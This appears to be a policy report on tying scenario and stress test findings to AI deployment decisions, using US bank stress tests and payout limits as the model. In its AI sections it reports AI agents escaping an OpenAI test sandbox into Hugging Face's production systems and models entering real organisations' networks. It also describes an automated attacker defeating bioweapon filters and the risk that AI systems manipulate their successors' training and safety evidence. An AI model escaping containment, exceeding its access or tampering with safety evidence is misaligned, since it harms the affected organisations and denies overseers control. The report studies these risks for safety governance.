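# Tying scenario and stress test results to AI deployment and scaling decisions

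## Scenario findings and the decisions they could govern

Tying scenario and stress test results to AI deployment and scaling decisions means deciding in advance which result will stop, delay or restrict which step in a model's development, from the start of training to public release. AI companies already describe how their systems could help cause a catastrophe, rehearse their response, and pay people to attack their safeguards. But what then happens to the model mostly depends on the judgement of whoever reads the results. Large banks work under a stricter arrangement, which is the closest working precedent.

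Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates what large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The estimate helps set how much capital (roughly, shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. The usual measure is the CET1 ratio, a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. For example, the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists Goldman Sachs's requirement as 11.4 percent: a 4.5 percent minimum that applies to every bank, a 3.5 percent surcharge for the largest global banks, and a 3.4 percent stress capital buffer, the part based on the test.

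If Goldman's ratio fell to 10 percent, it would be 5.5 points above the minimum, or about 80 percent of the 6.9-point cushion it needs. *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, would then limit its combined dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses for the quarter to 60 percent of recent income. The cap would be 40 percent at a ratio of 9 percent and 20 percent at 7.5 percent, and at 6 percent the payouts would stop. These figures assume that CET1 is the tightest of the several ratios in the rule. The limits apply without anyone having to decide that the situation is serious enough. However, the 2026 stress test changed no bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve's board voted in February 2026 to leave the buffers where they were until 2027.

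*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet connections or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi describes the planning as mainly about educating members of Congress. She doesn't connect the outcome of any exercise to a decision about a model, though companies may have such connections that they don't describe to reporters.

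A better-documented memo appears in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's public list of safety goals. On 29 March 2026, Anthropic's leadership received an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve the company's safeguards. Anthropic had promised to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't, and on 5 May it announced that it wouldn't. Anthropic did draw on the report for a major project covering certain future models, but it had committed only to making an announcement by a certain date. The report was therefore an advisory finding, which decision makers may consider but are free to set aside. Under a binding rule, a stated finding determines the decision unless a named body overrides it on the record.

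### Scenarios, stress tests and capability evaluations

Scenario analysis examines how a given series of events would affect an organisation or the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, for example, describes an exercise in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, and then signs of foreign interference.

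A stress test measures how far defences or reserves hold under severe but specified conditions. The European bank guidelines reproduced by Better Regulation (2018) define a solvency stress test as one that measures the effect of given developments on a bank's capital. Anthropic ran a similar test on the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. According to the roadmap, it built an automated attacker and tested it against three generations of filter on eight questions. In all 24 combinations of filter and question, the attacker matched or beat the best entry from human bounty hunters, and it took one or two days instead of weeks to months. Anthropic recorded this as a completed goal for its attack team, but the roadmap doesn't tie any decision about a model to it.

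A reverse stress test starts from an assumed failure and works back to the events that could produce it. For example, a developer might assume that a foreign intelligence service has obtained a copy of the developer's best model, then ask which stolen passwords, ignored alerts and careless contractors could have allowed this to happen.

US bank regulators treat scenario analysis and stress testing as separate techniques, and in the guidance summarised by the Federal Reserve they ask only that results "inform decision-making". So even in banking, most of this work is advisory. Only one test, which the Federal Reserve runs itself, has a binding effect on dividends.

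AI developers rely most on a different tool, the capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. Some of these evaluations also use realistic scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts "threat simulation", which needs them, as a kind of capability assessment, but it still measures the model. If a company switches off its monitoring overnight, the model's capability score will stay the same, while a stress test of the company's defences should come out much worse.

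Scenario analysis usually reveals a gap, such as a missing technology, and doesn't produce a number, which matters to anyone who wants to base a rule on it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes an example from the AI Futures Project's own work. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group's members noticed that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme for verification to an earlier part of the scenario and changed their policy priorities to match. They also warn that a scenario doesn't show which of its details matter most, and that people who have written one tend to overrate its likelihood. A gap found this way can still be real even if the scenario never happens.

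### Five decisions a finding could bind

A model passes through several points at which someone could say no.

- Starting a training run. Once the run is over there is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and someone can steal it.
- Using the model inside the company. Staff and automated agents work with it before any customer does, sometimes through tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. Testing belongs here too.
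- Releasing it to customers.
- Widening access later on, by admitting more users, exempting trusted ones from filters, connecting the model to new tools, or publishing the weights. The last of these is irreversible in practice, because anyone with the weights can strip out the safeguards.
- Using it to build its successor.

The fifth resembles a case of internal use but carries its own risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems working inside AI companies could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. If they did, a later release decision would rest on bad evidence. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit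 human approval and assistance. The paper adds that nobody has settled what would make such approval meaningful.

Most public attention goes to the decision to release a model, which is the right point to address misuse by customers but too late to prevent theft or harm that a model does through its own actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) collects three cases from that summer. In the largest, AI agents broke out of an isolated OpenAI test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The two companies attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into the systems of real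 organisations. One of the models involved was for internal research only. Even a strict rule about release would not have applied to either of the unreleased models.

### The parts of a binding rule

Six parts are enough to describe a rule of this kind. The table compares the bank payout limits with a hypothetical AI rule whose numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Bank payout limits | An invented AI rule |
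|---|---|---|
| Finding: what the exercise brought to light | The bank's projected losses in the Federal Reserve's test | In a rehearsal, staff took three days to notice that a test agent had reached the internet |
| Trigger: the observable condition that sets the rule in motion | At the end of a quarter, the bank's cushion is no larger than its requirement | In a monthly drill, monitoring misses an outside connection for more than ten minutes |
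| Consequence: what must then happen | A cap on payouts at 60, 40, 20 or 0 percent of recent income | No agent runs with network access, in testing or in internal use |
| Deciding body: who establishes that the trigger has fired | The formula leaves little to decide; the Federal Reserve enforces it | A safety committee that doesn't answer to the product team |
| Override: who may set the consequence aside, and how | The Federal Reserve's board may allow a payout on request, if it judges that the payout fits the rule's purposes and the bank's soundness | A vote of the company's board, with written reasons to an outside auditor |
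| Condition for resuming | The cushion is back above the requirement at a quarter's end | Two clean drills in a row, with outsiders running them |

It is easy to confuse a stress test's finding with the trigger for a restriction. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2020), a bank's stress test result sets the size of its capital buffer, and dividend restrictions start only when its actual capital, as shown in its ordinary quarterly accounts, falls short of that buffer. The test therefore never stops a dividend directly. A scenario exercise could play the same role for an AI developer, with a single exercise identifying a condition worth checking every month afterwards.

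Deciding the consequence of a result beforehand also matters, although a regulator can respond strictly to a bad result without a standing formula. In June 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve (2020) published stress test results and capped bank dividends by special order, at the second-quarter amount and at a further limit based on recent earnings. Wells Fargo (2020) reported that the large banks would also have to resubmit their capital plans. Less than a week after the order, Wells Fargo said it would cut its dividend of 51 cents a share, according to Banking Dive. But the Federal Reserve had legal power over the banks and no dividend of its own at stake. An AI developer judging its own model just before a launch is in a different position and needs a rule written in advance much more.

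### If-then commitments and what they leave out

The if-then commitment already gives AI a template with most of these parts. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs, is the standard account. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he credits the name to an earlier paper. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing similar policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish one, four more joined them later, and twelve had done so when METR counted.

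A developer can commit to delaying the release or further development of a model that has a certain capability until certain safeguards are in place. In Karnofsky's detailed example, the "tripwire" is the ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance, say better than one in ten, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

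Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is harder. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment to see whether they produced a weapon more often than a control group, but running it is out of the question. Karnofsky lists more practical alternatives: laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, questions drawn from records of human experts coaching novices, and plain tests of biology or chemistry knowledge. The plain tests are easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model has the dangerous capability. He therefore suggests leaving a margin by requiring the safeguards once the tests suggest that the capability is near.

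There is a good case for putting a capability in the "if". People who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can sign the same commitment, because the second group expects to have to do little more than the testing. The developer also learns which safeguards it will need and can start building them. In the terms of the table, the tripwire is the trigger, delay is the consequence, and the override is the "escape clause" that Karnofsky allows for in case a developer outside the commitment is close to building something more capable. It is less clear how firmly companies have held to the delay. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called on Anthropic to reverse its retreat from pause commitments.

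A capability used as the "if" can come true and stay true, after which it no longer separates safe periods from dangerous ones. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that even the best models were probably not close to his tripwire, but by February 2026 Anthropic's roadmap described the company's most powerful models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help towards such chemical and biological weapons. Once the condition is met, safety depends on whether the safeguards work, which is what stress tests and scenarios examine.

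Karnofsky's framework allows for safeguard testing, in which attack teams try to break the protections and the developer treats them as sufficient only if the teams fail. A strict reader could add that a developer whose filters later stop working has broken the commitment and must withdraw the model. Karnofsky doesn't state this in the primer, or say how quickly a developer must notice the failure. He says the framework suits preventable risks and fits badly where harm builds up through many small incidents and the best course is to notice and react. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) draws much the same boundary. It compares these policies with China's four emergency phases (prevent, warn, respond, recover) and finds that they closely match the proactive ones, prevention and warning.

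The incidents of summer 2026 fall largely outside that boundary. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same three enabling conditions in every case: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a path to the internet. All three concern the model's surroundings. Detection was also slow, at least at Anthropic, where the earliest incident dated from April but wasn't found until a review in late July. The institute's tabletop exercises on a loss of control at an AI lab, held in April and June 2025, had already shown monitoring and response lagging well behind what models could do.

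Model capability still mattered. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had run into the same weakness in the test environment and stopped without getting through it. The failure involved both an existing weakness and a new model able to get through it, so a trigger that tracked only one of them would have missed part of what went wrong.

Outside events can also change the risk, even if the developer changes nothing. Karnofsky notes in an appendix that tight control of DNA synthesis might make some weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice. Conversely, if a large synthesis company stopped screening its orders, the same model with the same filters would become more dangerous, but its evaluation scores would not change.

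## How a bank's stress result becomes a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve's stress test starts with a hypothetical recession and ends with a bank's capital requirement, expressed as a percentage. The last steps are arithmetic that anyone can check, but the scenario and the loss models take much more judgement, and banks have sued for a say in them.

The test applies to US parent companies of banks with assets averaging at least $100 billion over four quarters, and to the US holding companies of large foreign banks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a company that shrinks stays covered until its assets have been below $100 billion for four quarters in a row. The number of banks tested rose from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026 because the smaller ones usually take the test only every other year.

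### From a scenario to a buffer

The Federal Reserve first publishes a "severely adverse" scenario. The 2026 scenario is a severe global recession with heightened stress in real estate and corporate debt markets (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), a policy note that criticises the test, unemployment in these scenarios usually climbs to at least 10 percent, while house, commercial property and share prices fall, along with interest rates. The Federal Reserve tests every bank against the same scenario, which is not a forecast.

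Banks then supply data on their finances and risks, mostly through their regular reports to the regulator. The Federal Reserve runs these data through its own models to project each bank's losses, revenues, expenses and capital over nine quarters. Banks can't substitute their own estimates of how their loans would perform.

Each bank must also write a capital plan, which its board of directors approves and submits by 5 April. The plan must include at least one stress scenario that the bank designs around its own weak points. The Federal Reserve considers the bank's own stress testing when it reviews the plan, but doesn't use it in the formula for the buffer.

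To calculate the buffer, the Federal Reserve takes the bank's CET1 ratio at the end of the previous year and subtracts the lowest ratio it projects for any quarter of the scenario. It then adds one year of the bank's planned common dividends, as a share of risk-weighted assets in the quarter when the ratio is lowest. The buffer is this total or 2.5 percent, whichever is larger.

> Stress capital buffer = the greater of 2.5% and [(starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)]

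The dividends counted are those in the fourth to seventh quarters of the projection, and share buybacks are excluded. For a plan submitted in April, these quarters run from October to the following September, the same year the new buffer will apply.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 12.0 percent, or $120 billion of capital. In the scenario, its ratio falls 3.0 points to a low of 9.0 percent. It plans to pay $6 billion in dividends over the relevant year, which is 0.6 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its stress capital buffer is therefore 3.6 percent. Adding the 4.5 percent minimum and a 1.5 percent surcharge for being one of the largest global banks gives a requirement of 9.6 percent, or $96 billion, which is $24 billion less than the bank has.

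The buffer depends on how far the ratio falls, and the level it falls from makes no difference. If the same bank had started at 15 percent and lost the same 3 points, its buffer would still be 3.6 percent. Extra capital gives a bank more room above its requirement but doesn't lower the requirement itself. To do that, the bank has to hold assets that lose less in the scenario, earn more during it, or plan a smaller dividend. (Or it can persuade the Federal Reserve to change the scenario or the models, which is where much of the argument has gone.)

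The 2.5 percent floor sets the buffer for 14 of the 33 banks on the Federal Reserve's June 2026 list. Two of those are newcomers that receive the floor by default. For the other 12, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, the stress test produces the same buffer as a fixed 2.5 percent rule would. Deutsche Bank's main US holding company has a buffer of 11.5 percent and a total requirement of 16 percent, the highest on the list.

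The Federal Reserve normally tells each bank its buffer by 30 June. Within two business days, the bank must check whether its planned payouts would exceed the limits under the new buffer, and reduce them if so. It has 15 calendar days to ask for reconsideration, and the Federal Reserve has 30 to answer, or longer if it holds an informal hearing or extends the deadline. The Federal Reserve normally confirms the final buffer by 31 August, and it takes effect on 1 October. In August 2025, the Federal Reserve announced that year's requirements but held back Morgan Stanley's while it considered the bank's request under this procedure for a smaller buffer, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* (2025).

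Under the rule, a bank whose risk profile, finances or structure changes materially between tests has 30 days to submit a new capital plan, and the Federal Reserve may then recalculate the buffer. Until the Federal Reserve approves, the bank may not make most kinds of payout. A bank that takes on a large new risk in November therefore can't rely on its June result to keep paying dividends.

### What a bank below its requirement may pay

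If a bad year cuts the example bank's ratio to 8.4 percent, it still has a cushion of 3.9 points above the 4.5 percent minimum. But it needs 5.1 points, made up of the 3.6 percent stress capital buffer and the 1.5 percent surcharge. It has about 76 percent of the cushion it needs, and the limits on payouts depend on that share. The table applies the bands in the Code of Federal Regulations to this bank, assuming that no other capital ratio is tighter and that the Federal Reserve has not activated the extra buffer it can require when credit is growing dangerously.

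| Share of the required cushion | CET1 ratio of the example bank | Most it may pay out in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 percent | Above 9.6 percent | No limit from this rule |
| More than 75, up to 100 percent | Above 8.325, up to 9.6 percent | 60 percent of eligible retained income |
| More than 50, up to 75 percent | Above 7.05, up to 8.325 percent | 40 percent |
| More than 25, up to 50 percent | Above 5.775, up to 7.05 percent | 20 percent |
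| 25 percent or less | 5.775 percent or below | Nothing |

At 8.4 percent, the bank is barely in the 60 percent band. The dollar limit depends on its "eligible retained income", which is the larger of two amounts. One is the bank's net income over the past four quarters minus what it has already paid out, adjusted for tax. The other is its average quarterly net income over the same period.

Say the bank earned $8 billion over the four quarters and paid out $7 billion. Leaving tax aside, it has $1 billion left over, but it earned an average of $2 billion a quarter, so the larger figure applies. Even in the mildest band, it may pay out only 60 percent of that, or $1.2 billion. Its usual quarterly dividend is $1.5 billion, so it has to cut the dividend by at least a fifth, and by more if it also buys back shares or pays discretionary bonuses, because they come out of the same $1.2 billion.

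The average-income option dates from 2020. Without it, a bank that had paid out everything it earned would have had an eligible income of zero, so the mildest band, which caps payouts at 60 percent of that income, would have blocked them entirely, just as the harshest band does. Some commenters on the draft rule had asked for a definition that would let the limits tighten gradually, and the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) adopted one. The steps in the table had looked gradual even without the change, which is a good reason to test any graduated penalty on realistic cases before adopting it.

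A separate rule applies to banks that are losing money. If a bank's eligible retained income is negative and its cushion is smaller than its stress capital buffer, it may not make any payouts that quarter without the Federal Reserve's permission.

### How the test came to bind

The link between the test and the payout limits took about eleven years to build. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve tried to restore confidence in the largest US banks by estimating what they would lose if the economy got worse. The government was ready to put public money into any bank that couldn't raise enough capital from private investors. Without that commitment, announcing that a large bank was short of capital would have been much more dangerous.

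In 2011 the Federal Reserve turned the emergency exercise into a yearly review of banks' capital plans. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules* (2014) applied this review to bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets, half the present threshold. A bank had to show that it could stay above its minimum ratios throughout the stress scenario while carrying out nine quarters of planned dividends and buybacks. If it couldn't, the Federal Reserve could object to the plan and block the payouts.

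The Federal Reserve could also object on qualitative grounds. At the largest and most complex banks, it examined how well management identified and measured risks and calculated how much capital those risks required. A bank could have enough capital on paper and still fail because the regulator didn't trust how the bank had calculated its needs.

During the same years, the Federal Reserve was building a second system in its ordinary capital rules. It had a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, a surcharge for the largest global banks, and automatic limits on payouts that tightened as a bank's capital ratio fell. Large banks therefore faced both a yearly decision on their capital plans and a continuous limit that did not depend on the stress test.

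The Federal Reserve phased out the qualitative objection first. In March 2019 it ended the objection for most banks by exempting any that had been through four assessments and passed the qualitative part of the fourth. Eventually no bank could still receive a qualitative objection, and the Federal Reserve removed it from the rule.

The rule of March 2020 then joined the two systems. It replaced the fixed 2.5 percent buffer with the stress capital buffer. The regulator also stopped objecting to banks' plans each year on quantitative grounds, since the automatic limits on payouts would now reflect the test. Banks no longer needed permission to pay out more than they had planned, provided that they stayed within those limits, which apply all year.

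The new rule was also less strict in some respects. The old review assumed that a bank in a severe recession would make all its planned dividends and buybacks for nine quarters, while the new buffer counts four quarters of dividends and no buybacks. Several commenters on the draft objected because some banks had paid dividends and bought back shares well into the 2008 crisis. Others wanted dividends left out altogether because the payout limits would restrict them anyway. The Federal Reserve settled on four quarters and also dropped a proposed buffer based on total assets without risk weights, which would have given the test a second way to constrain banks.

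The loss of the qualitative objection is probably the part of this history most relevant to AI. The buffer formula has no input for a finding such as "management doesn't know which of its systems are exposed." The Federal Reserve has kept one narrower way to act on such findings. If it finds material weaknesses in a capital plan or in the process behind it, it can order the bank to resubmit the plan, and the bank then needs approval for most payouts. This restriction applies until the matter is resolved, so the bank has a reason to respond quickly. An AI developer could copy this arrangement for findings that aren't numerical.

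### What the link has done to banks

Large US banks hold far more capital than before the tests began. The Federal Reserve reported in 2020 that the common equity ratios of the banks in its yearly review had more than doubled since 2009, and that these banks together held over $1 trillion of CET1 capital. The ratio has since levelled off. For the 32 banks in the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve reports that it fell from 13.2 to 12.8 percent during 2025, close to its level over the past decade.

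These figures compare banks before and after, with no untested group, so they can't show how much of the rise came from the stress test. Regulators introduced the CET1 minimum, the fixed buffer and the surcharge in the same period, and banks coming out of a crisis would have rebuilt some capital without any of these. The threat of a blocked dividend very likely had some effect, but its size is unclear. A better comparison would follow banks just above and just below the size threshold over the same years.

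The effect on lending is harder still to infer from the totals, because a bank can meet a capital requirement in different ways. The example bank at 8.4 percent has $84 billion of capital against $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. To get back to 9.6 percent, it could add $12 billion of capital by keeping its profits or selling new shares. It could instead shrink its risk-weighted assets to $875 billion, partly by making fewer loans. Both produce the same ratio, but reduced lending could make a recession worse.

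The Federal Reserve's stress test used to assume that banks' assets would keep growing through the recession, so that banks needed enough capital to go on lending. The 2020 rule assumes constant assets instead. Some commenters on the draft supported the change, some feared that banks would stop lending in a downturn, and some thought that even constant assets were unrealistic because banks would cut their trading positions under stress. The assumption affects the size of the capital buffer but doesn't require banks to lend.

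There is clearer evidence that the results can improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. The projected fall in the banks' combined CET1 ratio was 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026, the smallest since the buffer began. The group of banks changes from year to year, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the trend to higher projected revenues rather than lower projected losses. Interest rates had risen, banks were earning more on their loans, and the models projected that some of those earnings would continue in the hypothetical recession. Whatever the cause, a smaller projected fall meant a smaller buffer for any bank above the floor, except in 2026, when the Federal Reserve had frozen the buffers.

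Individual banks' requirements have moved much more. Goldman Sachs's fell from 13.7 percent in 2024 to 10.9 percent in 2025, American Banker reported, which means $2.8 billion less required capital for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. The requirement for Deutsche Bank's US business rose from 13.8 percent in 2023 to 18.4 percent in 2024, then fell to 16 percent in 2025. Such swings make it hard for a bank to plan, and they raise some doubt about how precisely one scenario a year can measure risk.

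In December 2024, industry groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests, demanding more transparency and a greater part in setting the rules. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and, from 2028, to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level, according to a report on a Chinese financial news site (鲍, 2026, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

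Averaging delays the buffer's response to new risks. Suppose a bank's projected fall is 1.6 points one year and 4.0 the next because the test has detected a new risk. The average is 2.8 points, so the buffer reflects only half of the increase until another test confirms it. The Levy Economics Institute concedes that averaging would currently make requirements slightly stricter, since recent results have been getting milder. It objects that the delay will matter when the trend reverses and a quick response would be most valuable.

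Michael Barr, the one governor who voted against the changes, thinks they will significantly weaken the test and, with it, banks' ability to withstand shocks. Barr had earlier favoured making the test nonbinding, while raising minimum requirements for all banks and leaving supervisors to deal with risks specific to individual banks. Similarly, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would rather use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions than to set capital. Appel calls the current test an increasingly hollow exercise.

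Neither of them wants weaker regulation, which makes this a serious objection to binding rules in general. Once a result costs firms money, they have reason to dispute every assumption behind it and to demand to see the models in advance. Public comment can correct errors, but it can also help a bank find assets whose risks the models underestimate, and it makes surprising scenarios harder to use. A purely advisory test avoids some of this pressure, though a bank can then ignore the result. Barr's alternative is to set a binding minimum separately and use the test to explore risks. It would work only if legislators or regulators were willing to set the minimum high enough to cover risks that the test no longer turns into capital requirements.

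### Silicon Valley Bank

On 10 March 2023, California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed despite being large enough to fall under the Federal Reserve's heightened standards. The bank had put a large share of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it sold some of them at a loss, its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

The stress test gave no warning about Silicon Valley Bank because the bank had not yet taken it. The bank had grown quickly, and the rules give a growing bank time to adjust. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank that crosses the $100 billion threshold in October 2025 doesn't have to comply with them until January 2027. If the Federal Reserve calculates that bank's buffer in even-numbered years, its first buffer based on a test would normally take effect in October 2028, three years after it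 crossed the threshold. Until then its buffer is 2.5 percent, however risky it is. The Federal Reserve can set an earlier date for a particular bank, but someone has to notice the danger and decide to act.

The same gap has persisted at First Citizens, which bought much of Silicon Valley Bank after it failed. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve still listed First Citizens with the default 2.5 percent buffer because the bank had not yet received one based on a stress test.

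Earlier testing might not have helped much, because interest rates fall in the main scenario, which makes long-term bonds more valuable. Capital ratios were also a poor guide to losses on these bonds. The Levy Economics Institute points out that US Treasury bonds carry a risk weight of zero, and that under some accounting and regulatory rules a fall in a bond's price reduces capital only when the bank sells. A bank full of long-term government bonds can therefore have a healthy CET1 ratio until depositors force it to sell them. The institute argues that the test still counts the income that high rates bring but misses most of the damage they do. It would like a scenario in which unemployment and inflation rise together and the central bank keeps rates high.

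Missing coverage was only one of the problems. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own conduct and found that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. The Fed's supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and they had done too little about the weaknesses they did find. This last failing is common when findings are only advisory. People inside the system knew some of what was wrong, but nothing forced them to respond in time.

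A binding rule for AI would have the same two kinds of gap. It could leave out the system that causes the harm, as a rule about public releases leaves out a model still in testing, or it could cover that system but require a test for the wrong danger. Extending the rule to more models fixes only the first gap. Fixing the second requires changing the scenarios over time and giving someone the authority to act on a danger that the standard test doesn't measure.

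### What makes the link work, and what AI lacks

Bank stress tests measure losses and capital in the same unit, a share of risk-weighted assets, so regulators can subtract one from the other. A dollar of capital also absorbs a mortgage loss and a trading loss equally well. AI safeguards have no common unit for comparing protection against different risks. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, for example, does nothing to stop a thief from copying the model's weights.

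AI has no such unit and may never have one. A developer can still write separate rules for separate dangers, each with its own measurement, such as how long monitoring takes to detect an intrusion. But the developer can't add the results together and let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, though this may not matter much for catastrophic risks.

Outside testing is easier to imagine in AI, and some already exists. The Federal Reserve chooses the scenario, runs its own models on data from the banks and publishes the results, and it doesn't profit when a bank passes. AI developers design and run many of the decisive tests on their own models, and outside evaluators generally need the developer's cooperation to get access. These evaluators can find serious problems, but they are in a weak position to insist on a test that the developer would rather not run.

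Any AI developer could make its consequences automatic and graduated without anyone's permission. It could publish a table like the one for bank payouts, with tighter limits on users, tools or internal access as its safeguards perform worse. A bank regulator can enforce the first limits without closing the bank, because shareholders and executives receive less while depositors can still withdraw their money and borrowers keep their loans. A rule whose only consequence is to cancel a launch puts much more pressure on whoever has to apply it. Most AI commitments have few intermediate steps, and people inside the company still have to decide whether the condition has been met.

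After the lack of a common unit, the largest gap in the AI case is the lack of legal force. If a bank breaks the capital planning rule, the Federal Reserve can start cease-and-desist proceedings, and the bank may also face civil penalties. The bank can't rewrite the rule to release itself, but its rights include requesting reconsideration and, once the buffer is final, challenging it in court. When an AI developer's commitment exists only in its own policy, the developer can usually amend it if it becomes inconvenient.

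## Why scenario findings often stay advisory

Bank regulators can turn a scenario into a capital requirement, but they usually choose not to. Some of their reasons also apply to AI developers, while others look weaker when the binding and advisory cases are compared.

### Reverse stress tests in the UK

*Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), published by the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, requires a bank to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the bank finds the risk of failure unacceptably high, given its own risk appetite, it must take effective measures to prevent or reduce that risk. Senior management or the governing body must review and approve the test at least once a year.

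The rule on reverse stress tests attaches no capital charge to their results. By contrast, the PRA's *Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment* requires a bank to have enough own funds to absorb the losses from ordinary stress scenarios, including the supervisor's. A reverse stress test would be an odd basis for setting capital because it assumes that the bank fails, so banks differ only in how likely that failure is and what they could do about it.

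Capital may also be the wrong remedy. The accompanying guidance, the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015), defines failure as the point when the market loses confidence in a bank and the bank can no longer do business. That may happen well before its money runs out. Under the guidance, the bank should plan realistic measures that account for how much time it would have to react, and consider changing its business plan.

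Suppose a bank finds in a stress test that the collapse of one large trading partner would make it fail. It could cut its dealings with that partner or arrange emergency funding. It could also conclude that the collapse is too unlikely to justify either, and if the supervisor accepts that judgement, the bank has complied. The bank has to run the test and act on any risk it finds unacceptable, but it decides which risks are unacceptable.

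The UK adopted reverse stress testing partly because earlier scenario work had been easy to ignore. Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing* reports that the Financial Services Authority, the PRA's predecessor, had found this earlier work at many firms less robust, and less embedded in senior managers' decisions, than it wanted. The annual approval at least makes it hard for a bank's leaders to claim they never saw the result.

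### Climate scenarios without capital consequences

In 2021 the Bank of England asked the largest UK banks and insurers to estimate their losses over 30 years under three climate scenarios. Governments acted early on emissions in one, late and abruptly in another, and took no further action in the third. The Bank said in advance that it wouldn't use the exercise to set capital requirements. Data and methods were still immature, and it wanted to gauge the size of the risks and push firms to manage them better. The results, published in May 2022, showed a projected average reduction in annual profits of roughly 10 to 15 percent.

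The Federal Reserve ran a smaller pilot in 2023 with six of the largest US banks, covering damage from extreme weather and the effects of a shift to lower emissions. It too announced beforehand that the exercise was exploratory and would have no consequences for capital. It wanted to learn how the banks were managing climate risk and what obstacles they faced. Its 2024 summary described large gaps in the banks' data and heavy reliance on outside vendors' models.

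Both regulators could have attached consequences to the results, but they judged the measurements too immature and wanted the banks to experiment. A bank that expects a capital charge has good reason to choose whichever untested method makes its results look best, which would have defeated the purpose of the exercise.

### The buffer freeze of 2026

Even the US stress test, the main example of a test with binding results, stopped setting banks' capital buffers for a year. On 4 February 2026, before running that year's test, the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep the old buffers until 2027. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that waiting for public comments on the test's models would let the board correct any deficiencies in the models before setting new buffers (Federal Reserve, 2026).

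The Federal Reserve still tested 32 banks, using models largely unchanged from 2025. It projected almost $708 billion in losses and a fall in the banks' combined CET1 ratio from 12.8 to 11.2 percent. The board had suspended only the update to each bank's buffer, so the limits on dividends stayed in force at the existing buffers.

Most of the affected banks would have been better off without the freeze. In *DFAST 2026* (DFAST is the Dodd-Frank Act stress test), the financial news service Risk.net compared 30 banks' results with those from their previous tests. Twenty-three had lost less capital than last time, and 16 of them missed out on a lower buffer. The other seven of those 23 were probably already at the 2.5 percent floor. First Citizens avoided an increase because of the freeze. The frozen buffers don't seem to have limited payouts much. 鲍 reported that after the test, large banks broke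 the 2019 record for the amount returned to shareholders.

Michael Barr dissented from the freeze and later voted against the final reforms. In his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), he objected to holding buffers at "outdated levels" when the new test would have reflected the banks' most recent risks. He had opposed opening the models to public comment because he expected the tests to stagnate, and he saw the freeze as a sign that they had.

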